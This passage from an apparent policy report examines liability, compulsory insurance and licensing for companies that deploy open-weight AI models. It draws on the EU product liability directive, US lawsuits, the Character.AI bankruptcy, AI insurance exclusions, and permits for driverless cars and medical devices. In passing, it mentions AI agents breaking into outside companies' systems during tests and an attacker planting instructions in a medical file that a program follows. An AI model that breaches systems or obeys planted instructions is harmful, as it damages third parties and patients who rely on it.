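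Under the directive, companies that only use a product they bought are not liable, but anyone who develops a product for their own use is a manufacturer. If the hospital's own staff had built the program around Qwen, the hospital might be liable even if it was not at fault, and that risk reduces the advantage of building a tool in-house.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work, and the loss of data not used for work. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) notes that the old €500 deductible for property damage disappears. Businesses cannot claim for their own losses, and people cannot claim for purely financial losses or discrimination, so many likely accidents with business agents are outside the directive. For example, the insurance company whose agent deletes its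 claims records would get nothing. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

### Proving that a model was defective

The patient must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which could be nearly impossible if it meant explaining why a model with billions of parameters misread one chart. The directive eases this burden in several ways. Once the patient has made the claim plausible, the court must order the German company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must presume a defect if:

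- the company fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example, and the patient does not have to explain what makes the system hard to understand. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

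Open weights help the patient because an expert can download the same version of Qwen, give it the same chart a thousand times and count the errors, whereas the developer of a closed model may have replaced it before the trial. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. The German company cannot produce training records that Alibaba never gave it, so a court could not presume a defect on the ground that those records are missing.

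The German company also cannot reduce its liability by blaming an outsider who contributed to the harm. If an attacker hid instructions in a medical file and the program followed them, the company would still owe the full amount, provided the program was defective. However, a manufacturer is not liable if the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. A well-hidden fault in a model's weights might qualify for this defence, although the directive lets member states remove it in some circumstances.

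### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

EU countries must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Austria's draft law was out for consultation until 12 November, and Januschewsky reported on 4 December that the government had still not put a bill before parliament. Austria is unlikely to be the only country to miss the deadline. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) reported in September that the Commission had opened proceedings against nearly all member states over other directives by sending them formal letters. There will be no reliable count of the countries that met this deadline until their governments have notified the Commission.

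The delay matters to claimants because a directive does not normally give one private party rights against another until a country adopts it. An Austrian patient would have to rely on existing law, interpreted as far as possible in line with the directive, or seek compensation from the state for its delay.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to help people harmed by a deployer's carelessness. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that the defendant was at fault, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law.

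Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about reviving the withdrawn EU proposal on AI liability, after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new liability act that also covered testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

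Kokalari's answer addresses only part of the complaint, because fines under the AI Act do not compensate victims. The product liability directive does not fill the gap either. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into that summer, is a company and so could not claim under it. A model still in testing may not count as on the market, which would also put it outside the directive. The dispute does not quite follow party lines. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute listed the centre-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law.

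### American rules and cases

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, addresses a narrower problem. It bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the insurance company's agent deletes a customer's records, neither the insurer nor the integrator can avoid liability by saying that the agent decided to do it. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case, and the defendants may still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, that they did not cause it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

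Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found the airline negligent, and ordered it to pay about C$812.

American plaintiffs have had some success suing over AI under older kinds of law. In *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, patients allege that an insurer used an algorithm to cut off their care. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but let the breach-of-contract claims proceed. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued the company that supplied screening software to employers. A judge ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable for discrimination as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part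 of their hiring to it. In 2025 the judge let the age-discrimination claims go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40. None of these rulings depended on who had trained the model, so a deployer that downloaded its model for free would probably be in the same position.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would instead make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If that rule applied to open-weight models, an American developer would take on the risk of every downloaded copy and earn nothing from most of them. It might test its models more thoroughly or stop publishing them. Moonshot would have little to fear from an American judgment unless it had assets the court could reach.

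In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026), like Buytaert, ties legal duties to what each party knows and controls, and opposes laws that make developers police everything others do with their software. California took this approach when it revised an age-check law, which now covers finished consumer applications and operating systems but not the software components inside them. The same principle would spare Moonshot from paying when an insurer gives an agent too many permissions, but it should not excuse faults that arose in training, while Moonshot still had control.

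### When the deployer cannot pay

Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it can lose. Suppose a deployer has $2 million and its AI agent has a 2% chance of causing $100 million of harm. Spending $500,000 on extra care would reduce that chance to 1%. The expected harm would fall from $2 million to $1 million, so the care is worth its cost to society.

The deployer sees much less of the benefit. Even if it must pay whenever the harm occurs, it can lose only its $2 million. Its expected payment falls from $40,000 to $20,000, so it would be spending $500,000 to save $20,000. (Strictly, the saving is $25,000, because the company has only $1.5 million left to lose after paying for the care.)

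Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that negligence can give a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause a stronger incentive to take care than liability without fault. Under negligence, a company that takes proper care owes nothing even if the accident happens. Taking care would therefore save a deployer with $2 million its whole expected payment of $40,000. That saving is still far too small to make care worthwhile for the deployer, but negligence lowers the amount of wealth at which care becomes worthwhile.

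| Rule | What care saves the $2 million deployer | Assets a company needs before care pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| It pays whenever harm occurs | $20,000 | About $50 million |
| It pays only if it was careless | $40,000 | $25 million |

The comparison assumes that courts can tell who took care, but with AI they often cannot. Still, it implies that a rule more favorable to claimants, like the EU's, may do less to make poor integrators careful.

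A judgment-proof deployer will still take cheap precautions. It would pay up to $20,000 to halve the probability of disaster, which may be enough to restrict an agent's permissions or have a person approve payments, but it would not pay $500,000 for expert testing. Companies can also limit what they can lose by putting risky work in a separate company with little money. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

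The EU directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for cases where the liable company is insolvent. Other proposals would make deployers buy insurance or make hosts accept liability for the models they offer.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI, which filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, appears to have been running on altered open-weight models, as several reports said. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays a sworn statement by the chief executive, Colin Adams, that the company had cut costs partly by "post-training open-weight models" instead of developing its own. Futurism reported an interview in which Adams' predecessor, Karandeep Anand, named DeepSeek and Meta's Llama as examples. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* dates the shift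 to 2025.

The Florida death came a year earlier, so the best-known lawsuit is not evidence that an open-weight model harmed anyone. The bankruptcy is more useful for judging whether a company that builds on such models can pay for harm.

Character.AI probably could not have paid for a very large liability. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts at more than $50 million. At a December auction, a buyer bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence and some other assets, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the cash part of the first bid is $24.7 million. If Disney also pays in cash,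 the two bids bring in about $45 million, which is less than the debts even before bankruptcy costs.

The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows, according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In such a sale, people with claims from before the sale generally have to seek payment from the proceeds, and the buyer carries on with the product. The court planned to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December.

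Legal costs contributed to Character.ai's bankruptcy but were not the main cause. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by the company's own account the business would have been unsustainable even without them. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, and in August it was losing $8–9 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. A company can therefore become judgment-proof for reasons unrelated to any accident, and a claimant who sues a solvent company may find it insolvent by the time of the judgment.

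The case gives less support to the theory's prediction about care. Character.AI had raised $150 million in 2023, at a valuation of $1 billion, so a shortage of money does not explain why its safeguards for minors were weak in early 2024. It barred minors from open-ended chats in November 2025, when it was much poorer but faced lawsuits, bad publicity and pressure from state officials. Kentucky sued it two months later. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls this the first such case by a state. The example of the $2 million deployer leaves out these pressures. They may have worked because Character.AI was famous, and a small company that sells scheduling software to clinics would attract much less attention.

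Claimants against Character.AI had a second defendant who could pay. Google had hired the founders and licensed the technology, as McKim (2026) recounts in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*, and it joined the January settlement. In July it also joined a settlement with minors in Colorado, according to MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026). Someone harmed by a small company's altered copy of Qwen may have no such defendant to sue.

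### Passing the loss back to the developer

An integrator that pays a victim may try to recover the money from the model's developer. It can do so under their contract if the developer gave a warranty that proved false or promised an indemnity, which is an agreement to cover someone else's losses. It may also have a right under general law to recover a share from another party that was liable to the same victim. The EU directive preserves this right but leaves its details to national law. The right does not help against a non-commercial publisher, who was never liable. A manufacturer can also agree to waive it against a small software company, which may protect a specialist that retrains a model for a larger firm.

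Free licences usually prevent deployers from recovering losses from the model's developer under contract. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers most Qwen models, supplies the work "as is" and excludes liability for damages as far as the law allows. Anyone who redistributes the model may offer customers a warranty, but only at their own risk, and must protect the original contributors from any resulting claims. Meta's Llama licence also requires users to indemnify Meta against other people's claims over their use of the model. If someone had sued Meta over a Character.AI chatbot built on Llama, Meta could have asked Character.AI to pay, but would have recovered little if Character.AI had gone bankrupt.

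These licence terms bind the company that accepted them, not the patient. Under the EU directive, no contract can limit what a liable manufacturer owes an injured person, so the patient could still sue Alibaba if its release was commercial. If the German company tried to recover its payment from Alibaba, however, Alibaba could rely on the licence unless national law overrides it. A court may refuse to enforce an exclusion of liability if the developer concealed a known fault.

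An integrator that wants protection therefore has to buy it from the developer or from a host willing to accept liability for the model. Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks, so it had a host with which it could negotiate an indemnity. The German company downloaded Qwen without negotiating with anyone, so the price it charges hospitals has to cover the risk.

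## Compulsory insurance for deployers

A law can require a judgment-proof deployer to buy liability insurance before it operates. The insurer can then pay victims, and the deployer pays an annual premium instead of facing a rare bill it could never pay. Supporters also expect insurers to make their customers more careful, but that is harder to achieve than compensating victims.

### How a mandate would work

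A mandate has four steps:

1. The law requires a deployer to prove that it has a certain amount of cover.
2. An insurer estimates how often it would have to pay and how much, and quotes a premium.
3. The insurer sets conditions, such as human approval of payments, and may inspect the deployer or test its system.
4. The deployer meets the conditions, pays a higher premium, or fails to find an insurer and cannot legally operate.

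The premium is the expected loss plus a loading, which pays for the insurer's expenses, its profit and the capital it must hold for bad years. The deployer in the earlier example owns $2 million and has a 2% chance, treated here as annual, of causing $100 million of harm. If the law requires $100 million of cover and the loading is 30% of the expected loss, the premium is $2.6 million a year. Spending $500,000 on care that halves the risk would cut the premium by $1.3 million, whereas without insurance the same care would save the company only about $20,000 in expected losses. A company that cannot afford both the care and the premium has to give up the risky product.

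A premium of 2.6% of the cover is not unusual. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives typical rates of 0.05–0.5% for cyber insurance and 0.3–3% for insurance against technology companies' professional mistakes.

However, the insurer has to be able to see how careful the deployer is. If it sets premiums by revenue and industry, the deployer saves nothing by being careful and no longer risks its own $2 million. Economists call this loss of incentive moral hazard, and it means that a badly priced policy can leave the public less safe than no policy.

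The amount of cover required also matters. If the law required only $10 million, care would cut the premium from $260,000 to $130,000, and that saving is much less than the cost of the care. Care would pay for itself only if the law required close to $40 million. And if insurers may exclude harm caused by AI, a deployer can satisfy the law with a policy that would never pay for the accidents the law was meant to cover.

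A liability insurer also pays only what its customer legally owes. For this reason, the comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warn that insurance probably will not work without liability. If injured patients cannot win their cases, the insurer has no losses of its own to prevent.

### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Most American businesses carry a commercial general liability policy, which pays when the business injures somebody or damages their property. Until recently these policies did not mention AI, so courts would have had to decide whether they covered it. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many insurers use. In January 2026 it made three exclusions for generative AI available. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions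 Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's descriptions:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by Big "I", a trade association for insurance agents. That definition covers nearly any product built on a language model. If an American company had sold the hospital program that misread a chart, a policy with CG 35 08 attached would probably not pay for the overdose.

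Bodily injury was one of the few AI risks that ordinary policies still covered. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reproduces a chart from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, showing how far eight kinds of business insurance covered 14 AI risks in October 2025. Coverage was available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for nine and excluded for 90.

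Allen reports that more than 60 insurers have filed to use AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of requests. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that a review of state filings had found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026. Despite the title, these records are filings, not policies. An insurer may obtain permission to use an exclusion and then not use it, and AIG said it had no plans to use them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer Jergler interviewed in July, thought it might take some time to learn how widely insurers use the exclusions.

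Some insurers want broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley's applies to any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a deployer could lose its cover because a claimant's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint. Verisk confirmed in July that it was working on exclusions for AI agents. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

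A small specialist market is growing at the same time. These are some of the products that Allen describes:

| Seller | What it offers | Largest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Pays if a model's measured performance falls below an agreed level | Not given |
| Armilla | Covers errors, underperformance and regulatory violations | $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Covers AI agents that pass its own standard, AIUC-1 | $50 million |
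| AXA XL | Adds AI risks to a cyber policy, for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models | Not given |

AIUC's policy comes closest to what supporters of a mandate have in mind. To get cover, a company must earn certification against AIUC-1, and outside evaluators check its system every quarter. AIUC can therefore notice if a deployer retrains its model or gives its agent new permissions. This does not show that certified companies have fewer accidents, and AIUC gains customers if buyers believe they do.

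AXA XL's product does not cover companies that only use an outside service such as ChatGPT. Allen explains that insurers find it easier to judge a risk when the customer controls both the model and its deployment. A company that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers falls between these two cases. Its insurer can test the exact file in use and know that it will not change unexpectedly, but cannot examine the training data. Whether a downloaded model counts as the company's "own" would depend on the policy's wording.

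Specialist cover is still scarce for the companies that would need it most. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes found no replacement for the excluded cover from "admitted" insurers, which are licensed by a state that also reviews their terms. The deployer in the example could buy barely enough cover from AIUC to make taking care worthwhile, but a law requiring $100 million of cover would force it to combine policies from several insurers.

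### Laws and proposals that require cover

California already requires insurance for one kind of AI. A company that tests or operates driverless cars on its public roads must show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. The state can enforce this rule because it issues the permits and a car is easy to see.

In 2020 the European Parliament proposed a broader duty. Operators of high-risk AI systems, including companies that deploy them, would have been liable without fault for up to €2 million for a death or injury and up to €1 million for property damage. They would also have had to insure themselves for those amounts. The European Commission left compulsory insurance out of its AI Liability Directive, planning to review the question after a few years, but later withdrew the directive.

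The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, with nuclear power as the model. Trout also supports a mandate, but only for a few leading developers. Trout's proposal would require cover of roughly $2 billion or more for named catastrophes, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and prohibit insurers from excluding them. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive is not independent enough to restrain the parent.

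Compulsory insurance for deployers would probably resemble Trout's example of a bad mandate, which requires many developers and deployers to carry about $100 million in coverage each and lets insurers write exclusions. Trout expects insurers to compete for this business on price, exclude catastrophes wherever they can, and do little to reduce risk, because their exposure would be spread over many customers with small policies. A requirement on deployers could forbid exclusions, but it would be hard to keep the number of customers small.

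Trout's preferred mandate would not reach Moonshot, which could keep publishing weights without buying American insurance. Deployers are easier to reach, but insurers have less reason to put effort into each one.

### Why a shared model weakens pooling

An insurer can offer $100 million of cover for a $2.6 million premium because it sells the same cover to many companies and expects few of them to claim in any one year. This arrangement fails if many of the companies have accidents at the same time.

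Suppose an insurer covers n companies, each with a probability p of having an accident in a year. Let ρ be the correlation between any two companies' accidents. It is 0 if the accidents are independent and 1 if either every company has one or none does. The variance of the share of companies that have an accident is:

p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If an insurer covers 1,000 companies and each has a 1% chance of an accident each year (p = 1%), it expects 10 accidents a year. If accidents are independent, the standard deviation is about three accidents, and the insurer would see more than 20 in a year less than once every 500 years. If the correlation between accidents, ρ, is 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 32 accidents.

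| Companies insured | Standard deviation at ρ = 0 | At ρ = 0.01 | At ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 points | 1.4 points | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3 points | 1.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.1 points | 1.0 points | 3.1 points |

Having a hundred times as many customers cuts the standard deviation of an insurer's average loss per customer by 90% if accidents are independent, but barely reduces it if the correlation between customers' losses is 0.1.

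One flaw in a widely copied model could produce such a correlation. Suppose about seven of the 1,000 companies have an accident in an ordinary year, but 323 of them do in the one year a century when somebody finds a way to exploit a model that many of them share. The average is still 10 a year, and ρ is 0.1. A 30% loading brings in enough for 13 accidents a year, so the insurer would need capital or reinsurance to pay for about 310 more in the bad year. It has to charge for that capital, limit the cover in each policy or refuse to insure the companies.

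Closed models also create this problem, and a faulty update from their developer could reach every customer at once. Downloaded copies avoid that danger, but attackers can keep exploiting a flaw in them until each deployer acts. An insurer could partly address this by requiring its policyholders to replace a model within a few days of a warning, which would amount to a recall limited to insured companies.

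An insurer could also limit how many of its customers use the same model. That would be hard in the open-weight market, where Kimi dominates American enterprises' spending. The insurer would also need reliable component records, because a customer that uses Composer 2 and another that uses Kimi K2.5 appear to have different models, but a flaw in the Kimi base could affect both.

Insurance markets can survive correlated losses. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world and caused between $400 million and $1.5 billion in insured losses. Trout cites early reports that cyber premiums did not rise much afterwards. But policy limits and exclusions helped keep those losses manageable, so customers bore part of the cost themselves.

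### Evidence from cars, oil and nuclear power

Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other American state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Even so, the Insurance Research Council, an industry body, estimated that 12.6% of American drivers were uninsured in 2019, ranging from 3.1% in New Jersey to 29.4% in Mississippi. Cars have number plates and police can stop them, but nobody can tell from outside that a small company has connected Qwen to its customer database. Without a check for insurance, such as when a company applies for a licence or a government contract, the share of uninsured deployers would probably be higher.

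Motor insurance has had mixed effects on safety. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) credits American insurers with funding crash-test ratings and lobbying for airbags, which contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. But Cohen and Dehejia (2004) compared American states from 1970 to 1998 and found that wider insurance coverage led to more road deaths, because insured drivers took less care. Insurers seem to have done more good by changing how manufacturers build cars than by supervising drivers. The developer of a freely available model is the equivalent of the car manufacturer, and an insurer of deployers has little means to influence it.

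American ports gave regulators a better checkpoint for oil shipping. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required ships to prove that they could pay for a spill before using those ports. For large tankers, the required guarantee was originally $1,200 per gross ton, or $120 million for a ship of 100,000 gross tons. The mutual associations that insured most of the world's ships refused to provide these guarantees, and some shipowners predicted that oil deliveries would stop. New companies provided the guarantees instead, and deliveries continued. A mandate can therefore create an insurance market even when established insurers refuse to take part, at least when the customers are rich and the losses are fairly well understood. Tanker spills fell sharply afterwards, but the same law also required double hulls, so the guarantees may deserve only a small part of the credit.

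The best evidence that compulsory cover can reduce accidents comes from underground fuel tanks, whose American owners must show that they can pay for leaks. In a study that Trout cites, Yin, Kunreuther and White found that costly leaks fell by more than 20% after one state closed its public clean-up fund and owners had to buy private insurance. The public fund had not charged according to risk, but private insurers gave discounts for safer tanks. Insurers could judge which tanks were likely to leak from their age, material and equipment, but they have no comparable list of risk factors for AI agents.

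Nuclear operators buy their first layer of cover, currently $500 million per site, from a pool called American Nuclear Insurers. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. The pool's engineers inspect each plant and adjust its premium. Its early prices implied a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000. According to Trout, a later study of actual incidents showed that the insurers' figure was closer.

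The nuclear industry's safety record is impressive, but it would be hard to copy for AI deployers. Allen notes that the United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places under a single federal regulator, whereas tens of thousands of organisations deploy AI. The regulator also inspects nuclear plants itself, so we cannot tell from the industry's safety record what insurers would have achieved alone.

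### Can insurers act as regulators?

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, since it covers software risks that change quickly and depend on a few common suppliers. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that cyber insurance did little to reduce policyholders' risk. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and they set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so stronger security earned little or no discount. They also lacked good evidence about which safeguards worked, partly because the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes did not want that information recorded. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

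Trout answers that cyber insurers have since improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on requiring certain controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. The business has also been profitable. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums. But a profitable insurer may have charged enough and excluded the worst risks. To show that insurance made companies safer, researchers would have to compare similar companies with and without it, as Yin, Kunreuther and White were able to do for fuel tanks.

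Trout also argues that crude premiums are better than none. An insurer that cannot judge how carefully a deployer uses an agent can still charge by the number of transactions the agent handles, so heavier use costs more. This would discourage some risky use, but it would discourage careful companies as much as careless ones, and the cost would fall hardest on small businesses.

The case for insurers as private regulators is weakest when they exclude risks they cannot price. An insurer that refuses to cover an AI agent sets no conditions and inspects nothing. If insurance is voluntary, the deployer may run the agent uninsured. If it is compulsory, the refusal becomes a ban that no legislature has voted for, and it applies to safe and dangerous systems alike.

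Allen wants the government to reduce such refusals by collecting incident data and licensing independent organisations to verify AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the licensing idea, paid for Allen's research. Connecticut adopted a version of the idea in June 2026. The state can license up to five verifiers from July 2027, and verification will give companies that volunteer for it some help in court. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will regulate AI well, but they also want governments to require incident reports, because insurers failed for two decades to assemble good data on cyberattacks.

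The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think concerns about the insurability of AI are exaggerated, according to Allen. They point out that existing policies pay some claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber risks, though that market took about 20 years to develop. A mandate introduced before the market is ready would either shut down many deployers or permit so many exclusions that it achieved little.

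Open weights do give insurers one advantage. An insurer with 500 customers that use Kimi K3 can download the model and test it once for all of them, which no small deployer could afford to do alone. The insurer would recover the cost through fewer claims, although competitors could copy the resulting safety conditions without paying for the tests. A mandate would make the tests a better investment by guaranteeing demand for insurance. The mandate would be most practical for a narrow group, such as companies that sell AI systems to hospitals, which could be required to carry $25–50 million of cover that does not exclude injuries to patients. Hospitals could check the insurance certificates when they buy, and insurers already know what medical injuries cost.

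## Licences, registration and duties for deployers

A hospital can ask for an insurance certificate because it chooses its supplier, but pedestrians cannot choose which company's driverless cars use the street, and job applicants cannot choose the software that ranks their applications. Only the state can check these systems on their behalf. It can require deployers to get permission before they use a system (a licence), to notify the state before they use it (a registration), or to meet standards of conduct that the state checks later (a duty).

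| | What the company files | Who decides whether it may start | How the authorities stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | An application with evidence of safety | An official | Narrow, suspend or revoke the permit |
| Registration | A notice with basic facts about the service | The company, once it has filed | Remove it from the register or prove a breach |
| Duty checked afterwards | Nothing in advance, though it may have to keep or publish records | The company | Find and prove a breach, then fine it or seek a court order |

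Licences, registration and duties differ most when officials do nothing. A company that needs a licence has to wait for one, but a company that only has a duty can carry on until somebody notices it. This matters for open-weight models because a company can download and use one without telling anybody. Regulatory schemes often combine the three methods, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems.

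### California's permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses driverless cars in stages. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to offer a commercial service. Under the rules announced in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each stage, and heavy vehicles must complete 500,000.

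California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists what the manufacturer must file. The main document is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. The manufacturer must also define the roads, places and conditions in which the cars will drive themselves, explain how a car stops safely if the system fails, and prove it can pay damages. The DMV must approve a complete application if the testing satisfies it that the cars pose no unreasonable risk.

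The permit has no expiry date. The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before suspending or revoking it, but can act immediately if there is an imminent hazard. It can also restrict the permit by limiting the fleet size, hours or types of road, or by requiring a person in the car.

The DMV used that last power on 11 November 2026 against Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. The DMV barred Waymo from freeways until it shows it has fixed the problem. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covered Waymo's commercial service and driverless testing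 but still allowed its cars on city streets.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them, although the order applied only in California, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. One state's permit therefore changed a company's behaviour across the country within days. But the permit had not kept Waymo cars out of construction zones. They had entered them in May too, and did so again after the DMV imposed an earlier set of restrictions.

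The DMV could act quickly because a single company develops the driving software and runs the cars. If a hundred taxi firms had downloaded the same free driving model, the DMV would have needed a hundred orders. Each firm would then have had to repair the model itself or wait for a developer that had no obligation to fix it.

According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies have permits to test self-driving cars with a driver, six have permits to test without one, and only Waymo has a deployment permit. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and the DMV accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service the following year. Losing a permit is a serious threat to a company that has spent billions of dollars and has no other way to sell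 its product.

The permit covers how the cars operate more than the software that drives them. A manufacturer needs new approval before it adds a type of road, a new area or a different vehicle, raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, or changes the operating hours. A new driving model is not on the list, so Waymo can apparently replace the neural network that steers its cars without a new application, as long as the cars stay within the approved limits and the information it filed remains accurate. This spares the DMV from reviewing every software update, but the safety case may end up describing software that the cars no longer use.

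### Medical devices and a change of model

American medical-device law deals more directly with a change of model. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most moderate-risk devices through the 510(k) process. The manufacturer files evidence that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, meaning that it has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective. The manufacturer may not sell the device until the FDA agrees.

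The FDA clears a particular device for a stated use, and the same rules apply whatever kind of model the device contains. If the German company from the earlier example wanted to sell American hospitals its Qwen-based program for reading charts and suggesting doses, it would have to show that the whole program is safe for that purpose. FDA guidance on off-the-shelf software makes the device's manufacturer responsible for code it did not write, so Alibaba would not have to file anything.

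The company needs a new clearance to replace Qwen with Kimi if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company judges this first. If it decides the change is minor, it records its reasons and proceeds without a new clearance, though the FDA may disagree when it inspects the records. A new base model in a program that suggests doses could hardly count as minor, because it may misread charts that the old model read correctly.

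Since the end of 2022, a manufacturer has also been able to ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes it expects to make and the tests each new version must pass. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This works well for retraining a model on more scans from the same kind of machine. It would be much harder to write a convincing plan for replacing Qwen next year with a free model that hasn't been chosen yet and will be picked because it is the cheapest.

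Open weights help a manufacturer comply because it can keep the exact file the FDA reviewed for as long as it sells the device.

The FDA's power depends on what the seller says the product is for. A general-purpose chatbot needs no clearance, even if a nurse asks it about a dose, because nobody has sold it as a medical device. Congress also exempted some software that advises clinicians, provided that they can review the basis for the advice themselves. FDA rules do not require doctors to register as manufacturers when they build tools solely for their own practice. The same copy of Qwen may therefore need clearance when a company sells it as part of a medical product, but not when a doctor builds it into a tool for their own practice.

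### China's filing system

China regulates generative AI mainly when a company offers it to the public. Its Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. They exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese bank that runs Kimi K3 only for its own staff therefore does not have to file anything under these rules.

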